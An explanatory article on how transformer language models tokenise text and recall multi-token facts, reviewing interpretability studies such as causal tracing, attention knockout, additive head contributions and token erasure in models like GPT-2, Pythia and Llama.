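# How language models recall multi-token facts and how tokenisation shapes factual recall

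## Tokens, vocabularies and how a transformer produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that continues text. After training on a very large amount of writing, it can complete "The Space Needle stands in the city of" with "Seattle", even though nobody programmed that fact into it. Researchers call this factual recall. They usually describe a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city where it stands) and an object (Seattle).

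Language models work on tokens rather than words. Tokens are the entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and each can be a word, a piece of a word, one or more digits, or a single byte. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it, using fixed rules that take no account of what is a name or a date. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes Piet|ro|Men|nea. None of the four pieces means much by itself, and "Men" is misleading. A fact is multi-token when its subject or object takes more than one token, as in many facts about people, places and dates.

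This creates two difficulties. The model has to assemble the subject from fragments before it can recall anything about it, and it has to commit to the first fragment of an answer before it has written the rest. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. How a transformer handles each difficulty depends on how the tokeniser works and on what happens between the first layer and the last.

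### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding, including its variants, is still the most common tokenisation method (Meister, *TokEval*, 2026). It began in 1994 as a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside them.

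Sennrich and colleagues use a toy corpus of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The program first splits each word into letters and adds an end-of-word mark (·), which gives a starting vocabulary of eleven symbols. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new symbol. Five pairs tie at two occurrences each (lo, ow, we, er and r·), and Sennrich and colleagues merge r with · first. The next three merges join l with o, lo with w, and e with r·. The vocabulary then has fifteen entries, including "low" and the ending "er·".

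To split new text, the tokeniser applies those merges in the same order. For example, the word "lower", which does not occur in the corpus, starts as l|o|w|e|r|·, becomes l|o|w|e|r·, then lo|w|e|r·, then low|e|r·, and ends as low|er·.

The procedure does not take meaning into account. A frequent string is merged repeatedly until it becomes a single entry, while a rare string stays split into pieces it shares with more common ones. The designer chooses how many merges to run, and the number has grown. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models that Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 entries. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-3.2, about 200,000 for Llama 4 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and 262,144 for Gemma 3. So a name that took three tokens in an experiment on GPT-2 may take fewer in a newer model.

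A model is also more likely to produce a string that has its own vocabulary entry. Meister cites causal estimates by Lesci and colleagues (2025) that a single entry can raise a string's probability by up to 17 times compared with writing it as two tokens. The usual effect is presumably smaller.

Current tokenisers usually start from bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any character in any script. Most also split the text with fixed patterns before merging, and merges cannot cross the splits. The space before a word usually becomes part of that word's token, so "Seattle" at the start of a line and "Seattle" in the middle of a sentence can be different vocabulary entries.

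Several token sequences can produce the same string. With the fifteen entries above, "lower" can be written in nine ways, since there are three ways to write its first half (low, lo|w, l|o|w) and three ways to write its ending. The tokeniser outputs only low|er·, the canonical split. A model is normally trained only on this split, because its training text passes through the tokeniser. It can still process the other eight because every piece is in its vocabulary, and experimenters have used this to test whether recall depends on the split.

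### Four ways to write 1776

Plain byte-pair encoding splits numbers inconsistently. Whether a number gets its own token depends on how often it occurred in the tokeniser's training text and on the arbitrary order of merges. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mapped the three-digit numbers missing from GPT-3's vocabulary and found no clear structure, so 710 may have a token while 711 does not. Longer numbers also split unpredictably. The blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) shows that the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3 split 2249 as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1. Recent years were more likely to be single tokens because people write them often. A companion post, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), puts the range of years with their own token at about 1930 to 2020.

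Developers have mostly given this up for a fixed rule, and there are three such rules in use.

| Tokens for "1776" | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1776, if the vocabulary holds it; otherwise irregular | byte-pair merges alone | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| 177, 6 | groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and 3.1, OLMo 2, Phi-4, probably current Claude models |
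| 1, 776 | groups of three from the right | Arcee Trinity Large |
| 1, 7, 7, 6 | every digit separately | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 |

The older entries come from Singh and Strouse. For newer models, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) and *Benford's Curse* (2025) agree on Llama and Qwen. Models in the same family can tokenise numbers differently. The Phi model in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives each digit its own token, plus one for the space in front, whereas *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini group up to three digits per token.

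The evidence for Claude is indirect because Anthropic does not show the token boundaries. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service on two Claude models in September 2026, adding the digits of a forty-digit number one at a time. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it, up to the fortieth, as it would if the tokeniser grouped digits in threes from the left. But Anthropic describes the counts as estimates, and a tokeniser that re-divides the number as it grows could give the same totals.

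The choice matters at least for arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, written either plainly or with commas, which force the digits into groups of three from the right. Commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well, while extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help, so the alignment of the groups appears to cause the improvement. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the plain-form problems right, and in nearly all its errors the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites this work as the reason for grouping digits from the right, so that each token always stands for the same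 place values.

These results are for addition rather than recall, and the models date from 2023. But a year can also be split across tokens, and the position of the split determines how much the first token narrows the answer. If 1776 is split as 177|6, the first token fixes the decade and leaves ten possible years. A split of 1|776 fixes only the millennium at the first token, leaving a thousand possible years. A model with only a vague sense of the period could get "177" right and still miss the year.

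### From the prompt to the next token

Suppose a model that groups digits in threes from the left receives the prompt "The United States declared independence in the year". (Some tokenisers use a separate token for the space before a number, but that makes no difference here.) The model looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

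Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, both write a layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vectors $h$ change at layer $\ell$ like this:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

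The first addition comes from the attention heads. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. Only heads carry information from one position to another, so anything the vector at "year" contains about the United States came through a head. Heads cannot carry information from later positions to earlier ones. In "Pietro Mennea", the position of "Piet" never receives anything from "nea". Of the name's pieces, only the last can receive information from all the others, which is why many experiments on how models recombine split words focus on that position.

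The second addition comes from the MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently. Ferrando and colleagues describe a popular interpretation of this layer as a memory, in which each unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector by adding a fixed vector of its own. Much of the research on where models store facts starts from this interpretation.

After the last layer (the 48th in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, the 28th in GPT-J) the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another large matrix, the unembedding. The result is one score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

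$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can approximately split a logit into contributions from each component and see which attention heads and MLP layers raised the logit for "177" and which lowered it.

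### Longer answers and the product rule

The pass through the layers ends in a single distribution over single vocabulary entries. The model can therefore write "177" but not "1776". To get the rest, the program that runs the model appends "177" to the prompt, the model computes a new distribution for the next position, and there "6" has its chance. For a question $q$ and an answer made of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, the probability is a product:

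$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the token "177" and 0.8 to "6" when it follows "177". The probability of "1776" is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the tokeniser separates every digit, the probability is a product of four factors. Most of them may be close to one, since hardly any historical year in English text starts with a digit other than 1 or 2.

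Greedy decoding, which writes the most probable token at every step, can miss the most probable answer. Imagine a model torn over when American independence began. It gives "177" 0.55 and "178" 0.45. After "177" it is evenly split between "6" and "4"; after "178" it puts 0.95 on "3", for the treaty of 1783. Greedy decoding starts with "177" and ends on an answer with a probability of 0.275, although 1783 had about 0.43. (The numbers are made up.)

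A model's answer also depends on where it stops. *LLM-as-Jev* points out that when a tokeniser separates digits, the options 1 and 10 in a numbered list share their first token, so only what follows distinguishes them. If the tokeniser groups up to three digits, the two options have different first tokens. The same problem arises when researchers test recall of names. Geva and colleagues count a fact as correct when the model's next token matches, and they note that this token may be only the beginning of the name, such as "Wash" for "Washington". This is good enough for many research purposes, but it doesn't measure whether the model can finish the name.

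### Methods for looking inside

A model's output shows whether it recalls a fact, but not how. To study how, researchers need the model's internal vectors, and those outside the companies that build the models can get these only when the weights are public. Most experiments on factual recall used small models. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Their results are therefore good evidence about those models and weaker evidence about the largest ones.

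A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as a person's birth year, from a language model's internal vectors. If it works on people it was not trained on, the vectors contain that information in readable form. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, since later layers may not draw on it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and count only the amount by which the original score exceeds the random-label score. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because the vectors may contain it in a form too complex for the probe to read.

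The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the network had stopped at that layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no training. Applying it at every layer shows roughly how the leading answers change through the network. It is least reliable in early layers, where vectors may not have the format used by the last layer. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it tends to show the final answer in place of intermediate steps. Neither lens shows that the listed tokens play any part in the computation. Multi-token facts are harder to identify because the lens lists only single vocabulary entries. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears, the reader can't tell which of the many words beginning with "photo" the vector represents.

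Activation patching tests whether an internal vector causally affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the subject, saves a vector from one run and puts it into the same place in the other. If $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the logits of two candidate answers, the effect is $M$ in the unpatched run minus $M$ in the patched one. A large effect means that something in the vector at that place helps to produce the answer. Patching doesn't show what that something is, because it copies the whole vector. The result depends on the pair of prompts and on the layer and position patched.

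In ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with zero or its average value and measures how the model's performance changes. Geva and colleagues zeroed either the attention or the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive layers. If performance drops, either the model needed those outputs for these prompts or the zeros themselves disrupted later computation. If performance doesn't change, the component may still normally contribute, because transformers often have several routes to the same output and another route may have compensated.

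Attention knockout cuts the connection between two positions and leaves both vectors in place. Geva and colleagues introduced it to study the kind of facts discussed here. They set the comparison score between, for example, the final position and the subject's tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. They did this across a window of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. If the probability of the right answer drops sharply, information that the answer needs was travelling along that connection in those layers. Knockout therefore tests where information moves, while patching tests where it is held. Because the cut closes only the direct route, the same information can still pass through a token in between or cross over in a layer outside the window. The model may therefore ordinarily use a connection even if cutting it has little effect.

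## The city of a landmark: from a name of several tokens to a one-token answer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" as an example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Their tokeniser splits the subject into four tokens, The|Space|Need|le, and their model gives the one-token answer, "Seattle", a probability of 0.923. The model has to combine several tokens to identify the subject but only has to produce one to answer. As with Pietro Mennea, the subject's separate tokens give no clue to the answer.

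### Tracing the answer back to the name

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares a prompt with a damaged copy of itself to find which internal vectors an answer depends on. Researchers still use it widely, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes it as a central framework for interpreting and editing models.

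The model processes the prompt three times. In the clean run, the researchers save the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The noise is large, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and in the Space Needle example it cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. The indirect effect of that vector on the answer $o$ is the probability it recovers:

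$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, got right. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored vectors one at a time and found two places with a strong effect. One was the final position in the last layers, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from that position. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

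The last subject token stands out because only it can receive information from all the name's other tokens. At "Space", the text could still continue with "Shuttle" or "Station", so the model can't look up the Space Needle specifically until "le", though that token itself contributes very little.

The exceptions fit this explanation. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive position is "Windows", and its recall that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo does not depend on the word "Electric". In both cases an early token is enough to determine the answer. For NTFS, a file system developed by Microsoft, the decisive position is the last letter.

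Causal tracing can also separate the effects of MLP and attention layers. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. They also restored clean vectors while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The early vectors therefore help only because later MLP layers process them, and most of that processing is done by the higher layers. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar results, except that attention at the last subject token mattered more in the first few layers, where one would expect a model to join the pieces of a name.

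From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts, and they tested the idea by rewriting some. They treated an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as a lookup table, took the vector $k$ that arises at the end of "Space Needle", and computed an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris". They then changed $W$ so that $Wk = v$ while disturbing other entries as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6% on the same measure, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored. Hase and colleagues strengthened this objection by showing that edits also succeed in layers that tracing does not identify. Tracing is good evidence about which vectors an answer passes through, but much weaker evidence about which weights contain the fact.

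### What the model adds at the last token of the name

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the final position, which here is the token "of". Attention heads at that position extract the fact that completes the prompt.

In the Space Needle prompt, the enrichment has to be broad. At "le", the words "is in the city of" are still to come, and the rest of the prompt could just as well be about the tower's height or its architect. A model that retrieves facts at this position has to do so before the words that determine which fact is relevant.

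To see what the model retrieves, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary entries. After removing common words, they counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2, the list includes "Edition", "Ribbon" and "Mini" at layer 25, and "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple" by layer 35. In the upper layers, close to half of the top entries were related to the subject on average. When they used the average of the subject's raw token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of this information isn't in the embeddings of the name's tokens.

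The MLP layers supply most of the related entries. When Geva and colleagues zeroed early MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2, the share of related entries at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is crude because a word can occur in a Wikipedia paragraph without describing the subject, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

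In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined enrichment in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They froze the subject's vectors at one layer, so that every later layer received the same copy, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older finding that enrichment finishes early.

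Hochman and colleagues then tested how many of those early layers the model needed by skipping as many as they could, feeding the skipped layers vectors from a different subject. About five layers remained necessary in Llama and seven in Qwen, so no single layer contains the fact. The necessary layers were not consecutive in 33.1% of the routes in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. When the researchers searched the whole network, they also found a different, deeper set of layers that could do the same job for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. They note that a model may never use these backup routes in normal operation.

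Other positions appear to use what the subject's vectors contain even before enrichment ends, so enrichment and extraction seem to overlap. Hochman and colleagues supplied the subject's vector from a given layer to all the layers above it and filled the lower layers with another subject's vectors. This should have been enough if the vector were complete at that layer, but Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.05%.

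Most of their prompts also put the relation first, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The subject's vectors can then depend on the question, which is impossible in the Space Needle prompt because the subject comes first. In the few prompts with the subject first, the processing ended in later layers in Llama but not in Qwen, and the sample was too small to be conclusive.

### How the answer reaches the final position

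Enrichment leaves the information at "le", but the model makes its prediction at "of". Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when the information moves. They took prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts built by Meng and colleagues, and used only those each model answered correctly, which gave 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

Cutting the final position off from the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. In GPT-2, leaving a single subject token connected usually preserved the prediction if that token was the last one. When the last subject token was among those cut off, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This agrees with causal tracing, although the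 two methods disturb the model in different ways.

The 60% figure needs correcting because these models depend heavily on the first position of a prompt, whatever token is there. With the first position left connected, cutting off the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. In the Space Needle prompt, the first token, "The", belongs to the subject, so knocking out the whole subject would mix the effect of losing the subject with that of losing the first position. The relation figures have the same problem when the relation comes first. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, cutting off the relation caused a drop of about 20%, but less than 5% when the first position stayed connected. The peaks remained in the same order after the correction.

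To test whether attention heads output the answer itself, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at the final position. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, at least one layer's output had the eventual answer as its top token. Cutting the connection to the subject reduced both figures to about 30%. In GPT-2, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads do more than copy that vector's top token. Some heads also seem to hold facts in their weights. In 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2, a head's weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

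*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes this step differently. The paper studies prompts such as "The capital of France is", mainly in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. In that model, two attention heads carry the country's name to the final position, and a late MLP layer shifts the vector from the country towards its capital. Under the logit lens, the country becomes visible at the final position at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

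The two accounts can be reconciled, because models probably use both routes, in proportions that depend on the model and the relation. One of Lv and colleagues' two heads can map countries to capitals by itself, and Geva and colleagues also found MLP layers whose output ranked the answer first for 31.3% of their GPT-2 prompts. Lv and colleagues tested 15 countries in 15 sentence templates, so their account is best supported for facts of that kind.

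### Several weak contributions, one answer

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation acts as a query that selects the right fact from the enriched subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of this selection happens by addition. They studied the open model Pythia-2.8B on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, including seven landmarks followed by "is in the city of".

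An attention head's output is a weighted mix from several positions, so the researchers could calculate how much of its effect on a logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They called it a subject head or a relation head if that source contributed more than ten times as much as the other, and a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads raise the logits of things connected with the subject, largely regardless of the question. One of them outputs "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum, and another still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan comes from. Relation heads raise the logits of many cities, or many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

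The example below uses invented logits to show how the correct answer can become the most probable. The last column gives the probability of "Seattle" under a softmax over these four candidates alone.

| Contribution | Seattle | America | Paris | Chicago | P(Seattle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 37% |
| Relation heads | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 28% |
| Mixed heads | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 39% |
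| MLP layers | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Sum | 9.9 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 86% |

"Seattle" does not have the highest score in any of the four rows. The subject heads give the highest score to "America" and the relation heads to "Paris", but only "Seattle" scores well with both. Adding the rows puts it ahead by 2.8, which the softmax turns into a probability of 86%.

The model's wrong answers show the same pattern. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", Pythia-2.8B ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. A clean lookup should not rank Albania, a country with no connection to the Colosseum, or Rome, the city where it stands, so high.

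Across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out a few components that lowered the logit. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. For landmarks and their countries, the loss was 0.51 with the full model. It rose by 207% without the MLP layers, 250% without the subject heads, 375% without the mixed heads and 710% without the relation heads. Removing the relation heads therefore reduced the typical probability of the right country from about 60% to under 2%. The proportions were very different for other relations. For the main nutrient in a food, for example, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%. Chughtai and colleagues give no such figures for cities.

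Chughtai and colleagues did find heads that work as Geva and colleagues' query suggests. One attends more strongly to the subject when the answer should be a city or country. But they found only a few cases, all involving countries. The separation between subject heads and relation heads may also be less clear in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads favoured the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject had already moved to the relation's tokens. One of these heads raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head raised the scores of the same set of sports for everyone.

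### Relation before entity

Geva and colleagues inferred the order of events from where their knockouts did the most damage. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this order more directly by moving vectors between prompts. Agarwal used four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2) and eight kinds of prompt. The answers were capitals and official languages of countries, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. He uses "entity" for the item each prompt is about, which in factual prompts is the subject.

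Agarwal runs the model on "The capital of France is" and, at one layer, replaces the vector at the final position with the one from "The official language of France is". If the model now answers "French", the vector at that layer controls which relation the model applies. To test the entity, he uses the vector from "The capital of Japan is" and checks whether the answer becomes "Tokyo". He tests every second layer and records the first layer where the swap works in more than 40% of cases and does so again at the next layer tested.

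| Model (layers) | Relation takes control | Entity takes control | Gap | Gap at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 (32) | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

Agarwal gives the gap as "10–16 tested layers", but these figures are differences in layer number. He tested every other layer, so the gap spans five to eight tested layers, or 31% to 44% of the network's depth. The size of the gap varies widely with the threshold, from 4 to 20 layers, but the relation came first in all four models at thresholds of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

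In the French example, the vector from "The official language of France is" might already contain the answer "French", in which case the swap would only copy an answer and would not show that the vector carries the relation. Agarwal therefore also inserted vectors from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about France's capital. In the middle layers where the relation was strongest, the models gave the equivalent of "French" in 79% to 86% of cases and the equivalent of "Japanese" in at most 11%. The vector had carried the relation, and the model applied it to the country in its own prompt. In later layers, the equivalent of "Japanese" became the more common answer.

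The entity is already in the network before then. When Agarwal instead swapped the vector at the position of the country, the answer changed to match the new country in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, compared with only about 2.4% for the same swap at the final position. In the late layers, the pattern reversed.

These results confirm Geva and colleagues' order and extend it to newer models and to tasks such as forming plurals. They also show more clearly the interval when the subject's information is ready at its own position but does not yet control the output. They do not show whether the final selection works by query or by addition. A vector that specifies "language" would produce "French" either way, whether it directs heads to the right fact about France or raises the scores of all languages while the subject heads favour French.

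All of Agarwal's prompts put the relation before the entity, and none involves a landmark. For prompts that put the subject first, like the one about the Space Needle, the evidence for this order still comes from the knockout experiments in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

### How far the account reaches

There is good evidence, from different methods and several model families, that the subject's last token matters most, that enrichment happens early and that the subject's information reaches the final position late. The details of extraction are less certain because they differ between models and the evidence comes from small sets of prompts. Nearly all of the models studied have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

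The prompts are also unusually simple. Each is a short sentence with one correct answer, so they don't cover facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. They contain no competing information either. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. In Pythia-1.4B, they found one head that pushed towards the memorised answer, Warsaw. When they reversed and slightly weakened its output, the model repeated the false capital from the prompt in 88% of cases and gave the memorised one in 4%. This fits the additive account, in which the prompt is one more source of logits and a single strong head can change which answer has the highest total. But it also means that an account based on isolated sentences leaves out part of what determines the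 answer in ordinary use.

Most of these experiments also select facts that the model already recalls correctly, so they explain much more about how recall succeeds than about why it fails.

Restricting answers to one token has similar effects. Hochman and colleagues required the whole answer to be a single token, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only answers whose first token mostly identified them. Such tests favour well-known cities and countries, whose names are frequent enough to have their own tokens. Longer names would also complicate the sums. If a tokeniser splits San Francisco, San Diego and San Antonio after "San", relation heads that raise the scores of all three cities would raise the score of "San" three times. "San" could then score highest even if the model had not singled out one of the cities.

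After writing "San", the model must predict the next token from a new final position. Its attention heads could return to the subject's last token for the rest of the name, or use information they had already copied forward. An experiment that stops at the first token can't distinguish between the two.

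## Words split into pieces: how a model rejoins them

Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into n|ort|he|astern. None of these tokens is "north" or "east", and "he" is an unrelated word. Small changes in spelling can also change the split, so "Hawaii" is two tokens but "hawaii" is four. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give both examples in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* and argue that a model must store links between such groups of tokens and their meanings. For example, no general rule for combining "pat" and "rolling" would produce the meaning of "patrolling".

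Researchers call the joining of pieces inside the model detokenisation. Recalling facts about a landmark depends on this step because the model has to identify the name first. Three studies examined detokenisation directly. All of them used Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

### What fades at the last piece

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the vector at a word's last token retains information about the word's pieces. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe took the vector at one position and layer and predicted either the token at that position, one of the three before it, or the next one. They then applied the probes to the subjects of the 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly.

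After the early layers, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens at most positions. At the last token of a subject, however, their accuracy fell sharply within those layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon can't identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They also found it at the last tokens of split words and names in Wikipedia articles, and in Llama 3 8B.

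Erasure seems to occur where there are pieces to join. Single-token subjects showed no such loss, and the probes recovered the token before them almost every time. A shortage of names in the probes' training data is unlikely to explain the drop, because it should also have made the probes fail at the first and middle tokens of names, where the drop was much smaller.

Feucht and colleagues left dates and other numbers out of their test on names, because Llama 2 gives each digit its own token and they suspected that the model handles digits differently. Their test therefore doesn't show whether the model joins the pieces of a date in the same way.

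They also turned erasure into a score for finding the units that a model treats as words. At each token of a sequence, they measured how far the probability that the probes gave to each of the two preceding tokens fell between layer 1 and layer 9. At the sequence's last token, they also measured the fall for that token itself. A sequence of $n$ tokens therefore gives $2n+1$ falls, and the score is

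$$\psi = \frac{F_{\text{inside}} - F_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

where $F_{\text{inside}}$ is the sum of the falls for tokens that belong to the sequence and $F_{\text{before}}$ is the sum for tokens that come before it. Take "to Calgary", which Llama 2 splits into to|Cal|g|ary, and suppose that the probability falls by 0.8 for tokens inside the name and by 0.1 for tokens before it. (These numbers are invented.) The sequence Cal|g|ary has four falls of 0.8 inside it and three of 0.1 before it, which gives 2.9 / 7, or 0.41. The fragment g|ary scores −0.02, because both of its tokens also lose "Cal", which lies outside the fragment.

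A program scores every sequence in a document, keeps the highest-scoring one, discards those that overlap with it, and repeats until it has covered the text. For Llama 2, this produced 1,808 sequences that occurred more than once from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were names. The rest included fragments such as "enn State". The list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles.

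For Llama 3, the method found 892 sequences, about 5% of which were words or names. Many of the others were phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 joins larger units because its vocabulary is four times as large, which leaves fewer ordinary words to assemble. The score may also work less well on Llama 3, but it's hard to tell because nobody has an independent list of the units a model uses. Erasure is well supported, but the score is a poor way to list a model's words.

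### When the last piece stands for the whole word

The probes show which information fades at the last token, but not what replaces it. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the token's vector comes to represent the whole word, and that the model does this by drawing on an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary.

The first experiment tested whether Llama 2 represents words differently from nonsense. It used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling those tokens while keeping each in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" stayed at the end. A nearest-neighbour classifier then classified each item as a word or nonword from the vector at its last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, although the pieces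 up to that point also often occur together, so the difference depends on the word being complete. The classifier's errors were plausible, such as labelling "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

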